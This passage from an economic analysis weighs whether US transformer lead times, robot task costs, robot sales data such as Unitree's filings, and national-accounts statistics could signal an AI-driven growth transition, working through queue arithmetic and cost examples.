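Not all transformer manufacturers want to expand. A plant can take decades to break even, and Chopra and Boucher argue in *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* that manufacturers with full order books and high margins have little reason to take the risk. Margins on power transformers quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, according to Schwartz in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. Some manufacturers also doubt that demand will last. In 2026 the analyst Ben Boucher told the trade publication Channel Dive that they were asking whether the data centre boom was a "short-lived bubble". This makes the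 waiting list an awkward indicator of a growth transition, because manufacturers who doubt that growth will last are less likely to add capacity, which makes the list longer.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a factory works through its orders in sequence. A new customer has to wait until it has built everything ordered earlier, so

lead time in weeks = 52 × backlog / yearly output

A factory that makes 100 units a year and receives 120 orders adds 20 units, or about 10 weeks of work, to its backlog each year. The backlog keeps growing as long as orders exceed output, even if orders are flat or falling.

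If a factory makes 100 transformers a year and the wait is 128 weeks, its backlog is 246 units. Raising output by 30 percent, to 130 a year, cuts the wait to about 98 weeks. If orders stay at 120 a year, the backlog then shrinks by only ten units a year and the wait by four weeks. Getting back to 50 weeks would take about twelve years.

Buyers can lengthen the queue without needing more transformers. If they all start ordering a year earlier, they place one additional year's worth of orders, and the wait grows by 52 weeks. In principle, this could explain most of the rise from 50 to 120 weeks. Long waits are also the main reason to order early, so a long queue can lead to an even longer one. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers and utilities reserving factory slots increasingly far ahead, resulting in delays and cancellations.

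### The main series

Most published figures on American transformer lead times come from Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy where Chopra, Boucher and Schwartz all work. The table combines figures from several of its publications, including Boucher's in *The challenge of growing electricity demand in the US* and those in *Making the connection* (2025).

| Period | Power transformers | Generator step-up transformers |
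|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 weeks (all transformers) | – |
| First quarter of 2022 | 78 weeks | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 127 weeks | – |
| 2024 | 120 weeks (all transformers) | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | 138 weeks | 148 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | 143 weeks |
| 2026 | up to three years for large units | – |

The figures do not form one consistent series. For 2024, Chopra and Boucher give an average of 120 weeks, but Schwartz gives about 150 weeks for power and step-up transformers over two quarters. A different mix of sizes could explain the gap, since waits for large units ranged from 80 to 210 weeks. Most of the increase clearly came before the end of 2023, and the average has stayed between two and three years since then.

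The ten-week fall in the wait for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025 is doubtful. A quarter has 13 weeks, so with steady output, the wait would fall by 13 weeks if manufacturers received no orders. For it to fall by ten, orders would have to drop to about a fifth of output. Cancellations or a sudden 8 percent rise in output could have the same effect. In the same quarter, the wait for three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which supply factories and data centres, rose from 30 to 46 weeks, which would require orders of 2.3 times output. It's more likely that the survey covered a different mix of orders or that manufacturers revised their quotes, so quarterly changes are much less reliable than the trend over several years.

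Wood Mackenzie's public figures for 2026 are ranges, not averages. Boucher told Channel Dive that large power transformers take up to three years (156 weeks). The American Public Power Association quotes 18 to 36 months for critical components from a Wood Mackenzie report on data centre equipment, but Wood Mackenzie's summary of the report, *The US data centre electrical equipment market*, contains no lead times. A maximum of 156 weeks does not show whether the average has risen, fallen or stayed the same since mid-2025.

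### Old numbers and phantom orders

Wood Mackenzie sells its detailed data, so most people see only the figures that it releases or that journalists repeat, and some of these are out of date. In 2026, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* described average lead times as "now running near 128 weeks", which is the figure from the second quarter of 2025.

Some sources give a higher figure of 160 weeks for 2026, but they disagree about which equipment it describes. Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn't Wait for the Approval* applies it to substation transformers, and Energy News Beat's *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer* to generator step-up units. AlgeriaTech credits Wood Mackenzie with a range of 140 to more than 160 weeks for "standard substation units". Simple Thread also says that standard large power transformers now average 128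 weeks, although these are largely the same thing as substation transformers. The 160-week figure may come from a real 2026 survey, but it can't safely be added to the series without knowing what that survey measured.

Even a correctly reported lead time is usually the manufacturer's forecast of when it will deliver. An order placed in the second quarter of 2025 with a quoted wait of 128 weeks is due in the autumn of 2027, and no one will know whether the quote was accurate until then. Manufacturers have some reason to quote a long wait, since late deliveries can be costly and buyers who fear a shortage pay more.

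Averages also give little information about the shortest wait available. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* includes an interview with Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker who denies that there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the initial drawings, and blames utilities for considering only familiar suppliers. Tarver earns a commission on each sale, and his figure excludes the time before the drawings are approved. The magazine could not confirm how widely his account applies. Still, if a buyer can halve the wait by trying another supplier, part of the measured queue comes from purchasing rules.

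Duplicate orders are harder to detect. A developer that needs one transformer may reserve slots with two manufacturers and cancel the slower one. If a fifth of the orders in a 128-week queue are duplicates, the real wait is about 102 weeks. Data centre developers have good reason to reserve more equipment than they will use. Wood Mackenzie expects American data centre capacity to grow by 86 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, but T&D World's *Data Centers Project to Pump $65B into Electrical Equipment Market Despite Challenges* reports that projects with signed construction or electricity supply agreements already total 183 gigawatts. If developers ordered transformers for all these projects, more than half of the transformers would be for capacity that Wood Mackenzie does not expect to open by 2030.

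### Prices, backlogs and gas turbines

Prices are a good check on lead times because a buyer who reserves a slot and later cancels does not pay the full price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a monthly producer price index for transformers, which anyone can compare with copper and steel prices. If transformer prices rise much faster than material costs, buyers are competing for scarce factory capacity.

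Wood Mackenzie's price estimates suggest that this competition was most intense before 2023. According to POWER Magazine, Wood Mackenzie estimated that power transformer prices had risen 77 percent since 2019. It also estimated that they had risen only 15 percent since January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT's release. Together, these figures imply an increase of about 54 percent between 2019 and January 2023.

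Another check is to divide the order backlog in a manufacturer's accounts by its yearly sales, which gives the length of its queue in years. Auditors examine both numbers, but the result is only approximate for firms that make many products. Simple Thread reports a record backlog of about $168 billion at Siemens Energy, which includes turbines and long service contracts as well as transformers.

The queue for gas turbines helps to separate possible causes of the transformer queue. Solar and wind farms need step-up transformers but no gas turbines, so a boom in renewable energy should lengthen only the transformer queue. Both queues have grown. Simple Thread puts global turbine orders at 110 gigawatts, compared with manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70. If those are one year's orders, the wait grows by 30 to 43 weeks a year. The backlog of GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, reached 100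 gigawatts in the first quarter of 2026. The lead time for a new combined-cycle gas plant has risen from three and a half years in 2023 to five years.

Turbine supply falls even further short of demand in the United States. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* estimates that manufacturers allocate about 10 gigawatts of turbines a year to the country, while 14 large utilities have committed to 64 gigawatts of new capacity. At that rate, supplying those utilities alone would take more than six years.

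These queues are evidence of a real increase in demand for power, beyond what renewables can explain. They are weaker evidence that the demand will last, because turbine manufacturers also had full order books around 2000, shortly before orders collapsed.

### How much of the queue is AI

The transformer queue began to grow before the AI boom. Power transformers already had a lead time of 78 weeks in early 2022, and Channel Dive reports that data centres bought less than 2 percent of American electrical equipment six years ago. Wood Mackenzie expects their share to reach as much as 40 percent by 2030, so AI could become the main cause of the queue.

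The pandemic explains much of the initial rise in lead times. Chopra and Boucher report that manufacturers expected demand to fall and production of electrical steel and copper slowed. When demand rose instead, steel prices doubled. Utilities also stockpiled pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023. According to Schwartz, they then ordered fewer, and the wait for those units shortened.

Renewable energy had the largest effect on step-up transformers, since each solar or wind farm needs at least one. Wood Mackenzie estimates that yearly solar installations grew by more than 400 percent between 2019 and 2025, and that demand for step-up transformers grew by 274 percent. Demand for substation power transformers grew by 116 percent over the same period.

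Replacing old equipment adds steady demand. About 40 million distribution transformers, 55 percent of those in service, are more than 33 years old. Storms destroy others, and government subsidies for manufacturing led to a wave of new factories that needed grid connections.

Tariffs affect both supply and demand. Imports made up an estimated 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits*. Tariffs on these imports send buyers to American factories, which are already full, and tariffs on steel and copper raise those factories' costs. But higher prices may lead some buyers to repair an old transformer instead of replacing it, which would shorten the queue.

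Comparing types of distribution transformer could help isolate the effect of AI. Data centres, factories and vehicle chargers use three-phase pad-mounted units, while homes mostly use single-phase ones. Both types need steel, copper and skilled workers, so shortages of these should affect both. In the second quarter of 2025, the wait was 46 weeks for three-phase units and 24 weeks for single-phase ones. Terrapin Construction Group, a contractor cited by the National Law Review, reports waits of 40 to 65 weeks for pad-mounted transformers in 2026, based on its own orders. Wood Mackenzie expects the yearly shortage of three-phase units to grow from about 28,000 in 2025 to 44,000 in 2030, and the single-phase shortage to shrink.

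If the wait for three-phase transformers kept rising while the wait for single-phase ones fell, data centres and new factories would be the likely cause. That pattern would be better evidence of an AI-driven expansion than a long wait for power transformers, but it wouldn't distinguish a data centre boom from a growth transition.

### A long queue with modest growth

Electricity use in the United States is growing slowly for a country said to be near a growth transition. Short-term forecasts put the increase at 2.1 percent in 2026 and 1.5 percent in 2027. Such modest growth can occur alongside transformer waits of two or three years because demand for long-lasting equipment depends much more on growth in electricity use than on its level.

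Suppose transformers last 40 years and utilities replace 2.5 percent of them each year. If electricity use is flat, utilities order only these replacements. If it starts growing by 2 percent a year, they also need 2 percent more transformers each year, so orders rise to 4.5 percent of the stock, an 80 percent increase.

| Yearly growth in electricity use | Yearly orders as a share of the stock | Orders compared with zero growth |
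|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 1 |
| 2% | 4.5% | 1.8 times |
| 4% | 6.5% | 2.6 times |
| 10% | 12.5% | 5 times |

This is roughly what happened. Boucher notes that American electricity consumption had barely grown for two decades until 2021, and manufacturers had built their factories for that market. Wood Mackenzie estimates that consumption rose 7 percent between 2019 and 2024, or about 1.4 percent a year. In the example, growth of that size would raise orders by more than half. Together with solar farms and the replacement of unusually old equipment, it is enough to explain the observed doubling of demand for power transformers without a growth transition.

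A growth transition based on physical production would probably require electricity use to grow much faster. If use grew by 10 percent a year while transformer factories could supply only enough for 2 percent growth, the queue for transformers would lengthen by about 92 weeks a year. It lengthened by 28 weeks a year between early 2022 and the end of 2023, and has shown no clear trend since. Some buyers would give up or manage without the grid, so the queue might never grow by 92 weeks a year. Even so, the flat average since 2023 is mild evidence that no such expansion had begun by mid-2025.

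Forecasts for data centres imply faster growth in electricity use later in the decade. The American Public Power Association reports that Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to use over 400 terawatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2026, and to account for 68 percent of the growth in demand. If that share applies to energy, total use would rise by nearly 600 terawatt-hours, or about 14 percent of current US use. Given the forecast of 1.5 percent growth for 2027, growth would have to average about 4 percent a year from 2028 to 2030.

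Judging by the table, that would put manufacturers under severe pressure. But electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1960s, when the American economy was growing faster than usual but nowhere near several times as fast. So the transformer queue could become far longer than it is today without a growth transition.

### When a shorter queue means faster growth

Early in a growth transition, orders for transformers would rise faster than factories could respond, and the queue would lengthen. Later, machines might take over designing and winding transformers and building new factories. Supply could then multiply, and the queue would shorten even though buyers were installing more transformers than ever.

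The table starts with the factory that makes 100 units a year and has a 128-week queue. Each row shows what happens if orders and output stay at their new levels for three years.

| What happens | Yearly orders | Yearly output | Queue after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rises and supply does not | 140 | 100 | 190 weeks |
| The investment boom ends | 50 | 100 | 50 weeks |
| Automated factories meet much higher demand | 250 | 250 | 51 weeks |

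The end of a boom and a huge expansion of supply lead to almost the same queue, and only output distinguishes them. Anyone using lead times as an indicator therefore also needs to know how many transformers manufacturers are shipping. Public monthly customs statistics give a fair idea of this for the United States, which imports most of its power transformers.

The queue will probably shorten somewhat before the end of the decade for ordinary reasons, such as added factory capacity. Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion since 2023 to new and expanded transformer factories in North America, according to POWER Magazine. Siemens Energy plans to start production in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027, and the National Law Review puts the plant's eventual output at 57 large units a year. Hitachi Energy expects its $457 million plant in South Boston, Virginia, to become the country's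 largest factory for large power transformers by 2028. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the company is also building a $528 million plant in Gallman, Mississippi, which will start production in 2029.

Cuts to renewable energy subsidies should reduce demand at the same time. Largely for these two reasons, Wood Mackenzie expected in 2025 that the yearly shortage of step-up transformers would shrink from over 700 units to 140 by 2030. But Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, said in January 2026 that delays would not ease soon unless buyers changed their strategy (McDonnell, 2026, *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing*). If waits fall in 2028 or 2029, the new factories will be enough to explain the drop, so it will have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

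The time it takes to build a transformer factory could tell us more about a growth transition than the time it takes to get a transformer. In the economy where output is AK, fast growth depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. Simple Thread says a new transformer factory takes three to five years to bring into operation, and the Gallman plant, where construction starts in late 2026, is on a normal schedule. If manufacturers began opening factories within a year of deciding to build them, and shipments rose accordingly, that would be much stronger evidence of a growth transition than a waiting list of any length.

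## Robot task costs: when machines undercut manual labour

Transformers and data centres could multiply for years without replacing any manual workers. Firms will replace manual workers on a large scale only when robots do the same work for less. A robot's advertised price is a poor guide to whether it is cheaper than a worker, because supervision, repairs and mistakes can easily cost more than the machine.

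The robot task cost includes all of them. It is the hourly cost of hardware, repairs, energy and supervision, divided by the number of tasks the robot completes successfully in an hour, plus the cost of its failures:

cost per task = (P/T + u + w/k) / n + f × q / (1 − q)

Here P is the price of the robot and T the number of hours it works before it wears out. Repairs and energy cost u an hour. Each supervisor earns w an hour and looks after k robots. The robot completes n tasks an hour. A share q of its attempts fail, so there are q / (1 − q) failures per success, and each failure costs f, for example in broken goods or cleanup time.

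### An invented example

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works for 12,000 hours, about six years of single shifts. The hardware then costs $2.50 an hour. Repairs and energy add $1. A supervisor who earns $25 an hour looks after five robots, which adds $5 per robot. The total is $8.50 an hour. But the robot works at 40 percent of human speed, so it needs two and a half hours to do what a person does in one. It therefore costs about $21 to have the robot do an hour of human work.

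These numbers are inventions, and they leave out interest and installation. Changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Change to the example | Cost of one robot-hour | Cost of one human-hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.50 | $21.25 |
| Robot costs half as much | $7.25 | $18.13 |
| Robot is free | $6.00 | $15.00 |
| One supervisor for ten robots | $6.00 | $15.00 |
| One supervisor for each robot | $28.50 | $71.25 |
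| Robot works at 80% of human speed | $8.50 | $10.63 |
| Robot wears out after 3,000 hours | $16.00 | $40.00 |

Halving the price of the robot cuts the cost of the task by 15 percent, while halving the cost of supervision cuts it by 29 percent, as much as getting the robot for free. News of a cheaper robot is therefore weak evidence that robots are about to undercut workers.

The table leaves out failures, which can reverse the result. If a person earning $25 completes 50 tasks an hour, each task costs 50 cents. The robot completes 20 an hour, at 42.5 cents each. If 5 percent of its attempts fail and each failure costs $2, that adds 10.5 cents per task, and the robot becomes more expensive than the person. It is cheaper only if it fails less than about 3.6 percent of the time. (People make mistakes too, which would shift the comparison somewhat in the robot's favour.)

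Estimates that leave out these costs can give very short payback times. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker could pay for itself in six weeks, assuming it is as fast as a person and has no running costs. At the same wage, the robot in the example would replace $12 of labour an hour and cost $6 an hour to run, so it would take 30 weeks. At 20 percent of human speed, it would never pay for itself. Binder is writing about a future in which AI can do any cognitive work people can do, so it is reasonable for him to ignore supervision, but his figure does not apply to robots on sale now.

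### Why costs could fall slowly and then suddenly

Unreliable robots are expensive to supervise, and a small improvement in reliability can make a large difference if it means nobody needs to watch them any more. Infante illustrates this in *When Will AI Transform the Economy* with a firm that translates books. Human translators charge $18,000 for a book of 5,000 sentences. If a machine writes the first draft, at almost no cost, a translator can check it for $6,000 and redo the faulty sentences. The firm can also publish the draft unchecked, but each wrong sentence then costs it $50 in lost business.

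If redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch, the choices compare as follows.

| Sentences the machine gets wrong | Machine with human checking | Machine alone | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20,400 | $200,000 | People alone, $18,000 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | With checking |
| 10% | $7,800 | $25,000 | With checking |
| 3% | $6,540 | $7,500 | With checking |
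| 2% | $6,360 | $5,000 | Machine alone |
| 0.5% | $6,090 | $1,250 | Machine alone |

Reducing errors from 10 to 3 percent saves the firm $1,260, while reducing them from 3 to 0.5 percent saves more than $5,000, and the firm no longer needs translators. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would make the change more gradual.

Self-driving cars have followed a similar path. According to Infante, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could drive demonstration routes without intervention in 2010 but took about fifteen years before it could remove the safety monitor. Until then each car needed a paid person in it, so better driving saved very little labour.

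People still help robotaxis remotely. According to a reader's comment on the essay, each remote worker at Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, monitored 15 to 20 cars in 2023. If a car covers 15 miles an hour, a driver who earns $25 an hour costs $1.67 a mile, while a remote worker on the same pay who monitors 15 cars costs 11 cents a mile. The full cost per mile also includes the car, charging, cleaning, insurance and miles without a passenger. Fares are a poor measure of that cost, because a company may charge less to win customers, or more while its cars are scarce.

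Robotaxis are the best example so far of machines doing varied physical work without constant supervision, but the evidence on what they cost is poor. The only staffing ratio here comes from a comment about a company that no longer runs robotaxis.

### What a growth transition should change

Robots have undercut people for decades at welding car bodies and other tasks that repeat exactly, yet economic growth has stayed at its usual rate. In a growth transition, robot task costs should fall below wages for tasks that vary from one attempt to the next, such as cleaning homes, repairing vehicles and picking mixed goods from a bin. One such task would not be enough for a transition, because the tasks left to people would still limit output.

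Robot costs have to be compared with local wages. At $21 for an hour's worth of human work, the robot in the example undercuts an American who earns $25 an hour, but not a worker elsewhere who earns $5. Even if the robot's supervisors there also earned $5 an hour, its work would still cost about $11. Robots should therefore replace workers in rich countries first, and a worldwide transition would require much lower robot costs than an American one.

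Costs should also keep falling as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, each doubling of cumulative output lowers the unit cost by roughly the same percentage, a pattern known as Wright's law:

cost of unit x = cost of the first unit × x^(−b)

With b at 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20 percent, and three doublings roughly halve it. The cost falls quickly while few robots exist because each doubling then requires fewer additional units. An industry that has made 1,000 robots needs 7,000 more for three doublings, while one that has made a million needs seven million more.

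Learning curves often lower prices in ordinary times, so a falling robot price is only weak evidence of a growth transition, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. If only the hardware gets cheaper, the cost of having robots do an hour's worth of human work in the example cannot fall below $15. A steady fall in the whole task cost would mean that robots were also getting faster and more reliable.

A better sign of a transition would be robots doing more of the work of making robots, because fast growth depends on machines that can quickly produce more machines. The most direct measure is the number of hours people work to make each robot, including its motors, gears and chips. The parts need to be counted because a factory that assembles robots with few people may still buy parts that took thousands of hours to make. No manufacturer seems to publish this figure. The national accounts contain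 a rougher substitute, the share of income in electronics production that goes to capital.

### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens if robots can make all the parts of more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold by bringing most workers and firms closer to the standard of the best and moving office workers into manual jobs. Then robots take over the manual work, including building robot factories. Eventually the machines become microscopic, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

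The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The study tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots built with current physical technology, but with abundant AI to run them, would double in about a year. Better technology would then shorten the doubling time. The study expects robots to become twice as easy to make after one to five doublings of the robot population, which would let the same factories produce twice as many.

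Suppose the time it takes the number of robots to double halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something must slow the growth before then. The study uses animals as a guide to the upper limit on speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

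Binder gets a similar starting speed with a different method. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if the economy reinvested its output instead of consuming it. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change this, because they are only a small part of total output.

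Much of the speed comes from the assumed rate of reinvestment. The Y = AK economy described earlier reinvested 20 percent of its output and took about five years to double. If it reinvested everything, it would grow by 95 percent a year. If it reinvested half, it would double in about 22 months, close to the 20 months Binder calculates for that rate. Binder argues that competition would push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output. That is plausible for governments in an arms race, but less so for households that want to spend their new wealth.

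#### Objections to the doubling times

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar. Binder answers that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. He expects cheap oil to run out and estimates that replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

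Another reader pointed out that a factory running on solar power cannot copy itself faster than its panels produce the energy needed to make new panels. If that takes about a year with current technology, it rules out a doubling time of a month but not one of a year. Other readers thought the study's estimates were too slow, since some living plants can double in days and superintelligent AI might design machines that do the same.

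The learning rates are also open to question. According to the study, halving costs takes one to two and a half doublings of production in hardware industries and three in the economy as a whole, but only 0.2 for computer chips. One reader could not find the chip figure in the source he was directed to and suggested about two doublings instead. This makes little difference to the main estimate, which does not rely on robots improving as fast as chips.

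The tasks that machines cannot do might matter more. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because everyone whose job disappears can move to the remaining task. But a former warehouse worker would need training to wind transformer coils. If production doubled every year, it would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, which leaves little time for retraining.

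The argument also assumes AI that can do all the work people can do, and Binder himself writes that current systems are not close to this. He thinks the hardware is already good enough, since people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. If he is right, robots mainly lack a competent controller, and their task costs could fall within a few years of AI providing one. If hands, batteries and joints also have to improve, costs will fall more slowly. Whether the hardware is good enough is probably the most important disagreement about how much warning robot task costs could give.

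#### When costs might rise first

Robot task costs might at first rise relative to the cost of human labour. In the first stage the study describes, AI makes human workers more productive. If a warehouse worker with AI guidance does twice as much for the same wage, a robot has to cost half as much per task to compete, so robots could look less attractive even as output grew rapidly.

Binder also expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work as they rush to build robot factories. Physical goods would become more expensive for a while, and factories might hire more people. He estimates that, starting from today's economy, overall production would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four years. Robot prices, like transformer lead times, could therefore rise early in a transition and fall later.

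### Industrial robots and warehouses

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). About 5 million are now in use, up 9 percent. China installed 354,000 in 2025, up 20 percent, and the United States installed 38,500, up 12 percent. Installations fell by 19 percent in Japan and 8 percent in Germany.

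At 9 percent a year, the number of robots doubles in about eight years. To double it in one year, factories would have to install over eight times as many as they did in 2025. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies that annual installations will grow by about 7 percent a year after 2026. As a trade association, the federation has reason to be optimistic about robots, so its forecast is reasonable evidence that manufacturers do not expect an industrial explosion this decade.

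Robot counts are good because the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics Industrial Robots* draws on nearly all suppliers worldwide, either directly or through national associations. But the counts don't show how fast the robots work, how often they fail or how much supervision they need. Most industrial robots also do repetitive work in places built around them.

The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, but its summary does not give the year. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000, almost the same as in the invented example. Cheap hardware is therefore not new, and for decades the larger obstacle has been that engineers had to program every movement in advance.

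Warehouses are a better place to look for varied work. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). About 117,500 of them were for transport and logistics. These mainly carry goods, which is much easier than picking unfamiliar objects out of a bin. The published total does not separate robots that carry goods from those that pick them.

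These figures are less reliable than the industrial ones. They cover a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. Some of the 24 percent growth could come from the change in the sample.

Rental contracts could provide better data. The federation reports that renting is already the dominant business model for these robots in the United States. If a warehouse pays a fixed fee for each item a robot picks, and the supplier covers repairs and remote help, the fee is close to a task cost. The fee could still understate the cost if the supplier accepts losses to win customers. Neither side has much reason to publish it.

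### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots get the most attention because they could, in principle, do many manual jobs in buildings designed for people. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives the federation's first count of them: 7,000 sold in 2025. Many were not doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to collect data for training AI. Carmakers were testing them in their plants, in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per company.

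The International Federation of Robotics says that most current uses are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely. It also cites high maintenance and training costs and the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry. Because the federation represents companies that sell robots, its account of these drawbacks is more convincing than a manufacturer's account of its own pilot project.

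The number of humanoids is uncertain because definitions differ. The federation counts only models taller than 140 centimetres and excludes consumer and military robots. In its press release, it describes them as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that research institutions bought many of them. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, about thirteen times the federation's figure for 2025, but the two organisations may not count the same machines. Without a common definition, even a large increase next year could partly reflect differences in what is counted.

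#### What Unitree's filings show

The Chinese company Unitree, which went public in Shanghai in August 2026, has published the most detailed figures of any humanoid manufacturer discussed here. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025 and shipped more than 5,500 in 2025. The average price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*.

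The average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell 72 percent in two years, but the first price comes from very few robots. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) puts humanoids at 1.88 percent of revenue in 2023, or about 3 million yuan, enough for five robots at that year's average price. Going from five robots to 5,632 takes about ten doublings, so the price fell by about 12 percent per doubling, which is rather slow for a learning curve. Unitree also went from selling only a full-size model to selling mostly smaller ones, so the 12 percent does not measure how much cheaper any particular robot became.

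List prices have fallen further. The mid-sized G1 starts at 85,000 yuan and the R1 Air at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*, while comparable foreign models cost from $30,000 to over $130,000. In the invented example, replacing the $30,000 robot with a $4,300 one would lower the cost of a human-hour of work from $21 to about $16 if the cheaper robot were as fast and lasted as long, which nobody has shown.

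Unitree could also lower its prices without any technical progress. Its gross margin was about 60 percent in 2025, so its production costs were about 40 percent of what customers paid. If competitors force that margin down, prices will fall sharply even if robots cost as much to make as before.

Research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek. A university buys a robot to study it, so the purchase is no evidence that the robot works more cheaply than a person. If that share applies to all 868 million yuan of humanoid sales in 2025, other customers spent about 230 million yuan, and some of them wanted entertainment or demonstrations. The Straits Times' *What is Unitree*, another Reuters report, concludes that the company's success does not yet prove that humanoids can replace workers. Humanoids still struggle with dexterity and with working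 for long periods without help.

Unitree's revenue growth slowed to 69 percent in the first quarter of 2026, from 333 percent a year earlier, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026). Profit fell by 53 percent because of spending on research and marketing. One quarter is limited evidence, and these figures include robot dogs. But if humanoids had begun to undercut factory wages, demand from factories should have made sales grow faster.

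Unitree's filings are good evidence of sales and average prices, because a company can face penalties for false statements in a prospectus. But they are poor evidence of the cost of work, because they contain no figures for tasks completed, failures or hours of human help.

### What a usable series would need

There is apparently no official series for robot task costs. The best-known measure of AI progress, METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete, leaves out physical tasks, as Infante notes. Sales figures and company demonstrations cannot substitute for an official series. A useful series would need an independent tester, perhaps a national standards laboratory, to repeat the same measurements every few months.

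The tester could choose twenty paid manual tasks, such as cleaning a hotel bathroom, changing a car's brake pads and packing mixed groceries. The tasks, sites and standard for success should stay the same, so that better results reflect better robots and not easier tests. But robot makers can train for a known site, just as companies once trained cars for particular demonstration routes, so the tester should keep some sites secret and report their results separately.

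A test must count every attempt, including those in which someone rescues the robot, because a selection of successful attempts cannot show whether the robot still needs supervision. Small tests also reveal little about rare failures. A robot that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 90 percent chance of completing 100 without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no failures. At 20 tasks an hour, that takes 150 hours, so the test would not be especially expensive.

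Test results must show how much help robots get from remote operators. Suppose the robot in the example has no autonomy at all, and a person abroad who earns $5 an hour steers it full-time. Hardware, upkeep and labour again add up to $8.50 an hour, and one human-hour of work again costs $21.25. From the cost alone, a tester can't tell a robot that works mostly by itself from a machine that a low-paid worker operates over the internet. Customers may not care which one they get, but only the autonomous robot removes the need for labour. The tester should record the minutes of human help per task and price them at the same wage in every round.

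The results should include the cost at actual rental or purchase prices, speed, failure rate and the local wage for the same task. It would be strong evidence of a transition if, within two or three years, robots undercut local wages in most of the twenty tasks at both the secret and the known sites, while human help fell to a minute or two an hour. A fall in cost due entirely to cheaper hardware or operators would be much weaker evidence.

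## Growth statistics and investment: tests from the national accounts

If machines took over most work, the change would eventually appear in the national accounts, the official statistics of a country's income, output and investment. A larger share of income would go to the owners of machines rather than to workers, and output per hour of work would grow much faster. Many of these statistics go back to the 1940s in the United States.

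Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used the national accounts to test for what he calls an economic singularity, a point after which improvements in computing make growth rise rapidly. He defined its date as the year when growth passes 20 percent. From the 2015 working paper to the 2021 journal version, he concluded that the singularity "is not near".

### When better machines speed up growth

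The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet American growth barely changed. In Nordhaus's model, cheaper computing speeds up growth only if computers can easily replace other inputs, mainly labour. The elasticity of substitution σ, which earlier measured how readily one task can make up for another, here measures how readily machines can make up for workers. It determines who gains as machines improve:

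capital's share / labour's share = c × (AK / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income, and effective machinery per worker, AK / L, doubles, where K is the stock of machines, A their quality and L the amount of labour. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between machinery and labour, is 1.25, capital's share rises to 43 percent. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 36 percent, because labour has become scarce relative to machines.

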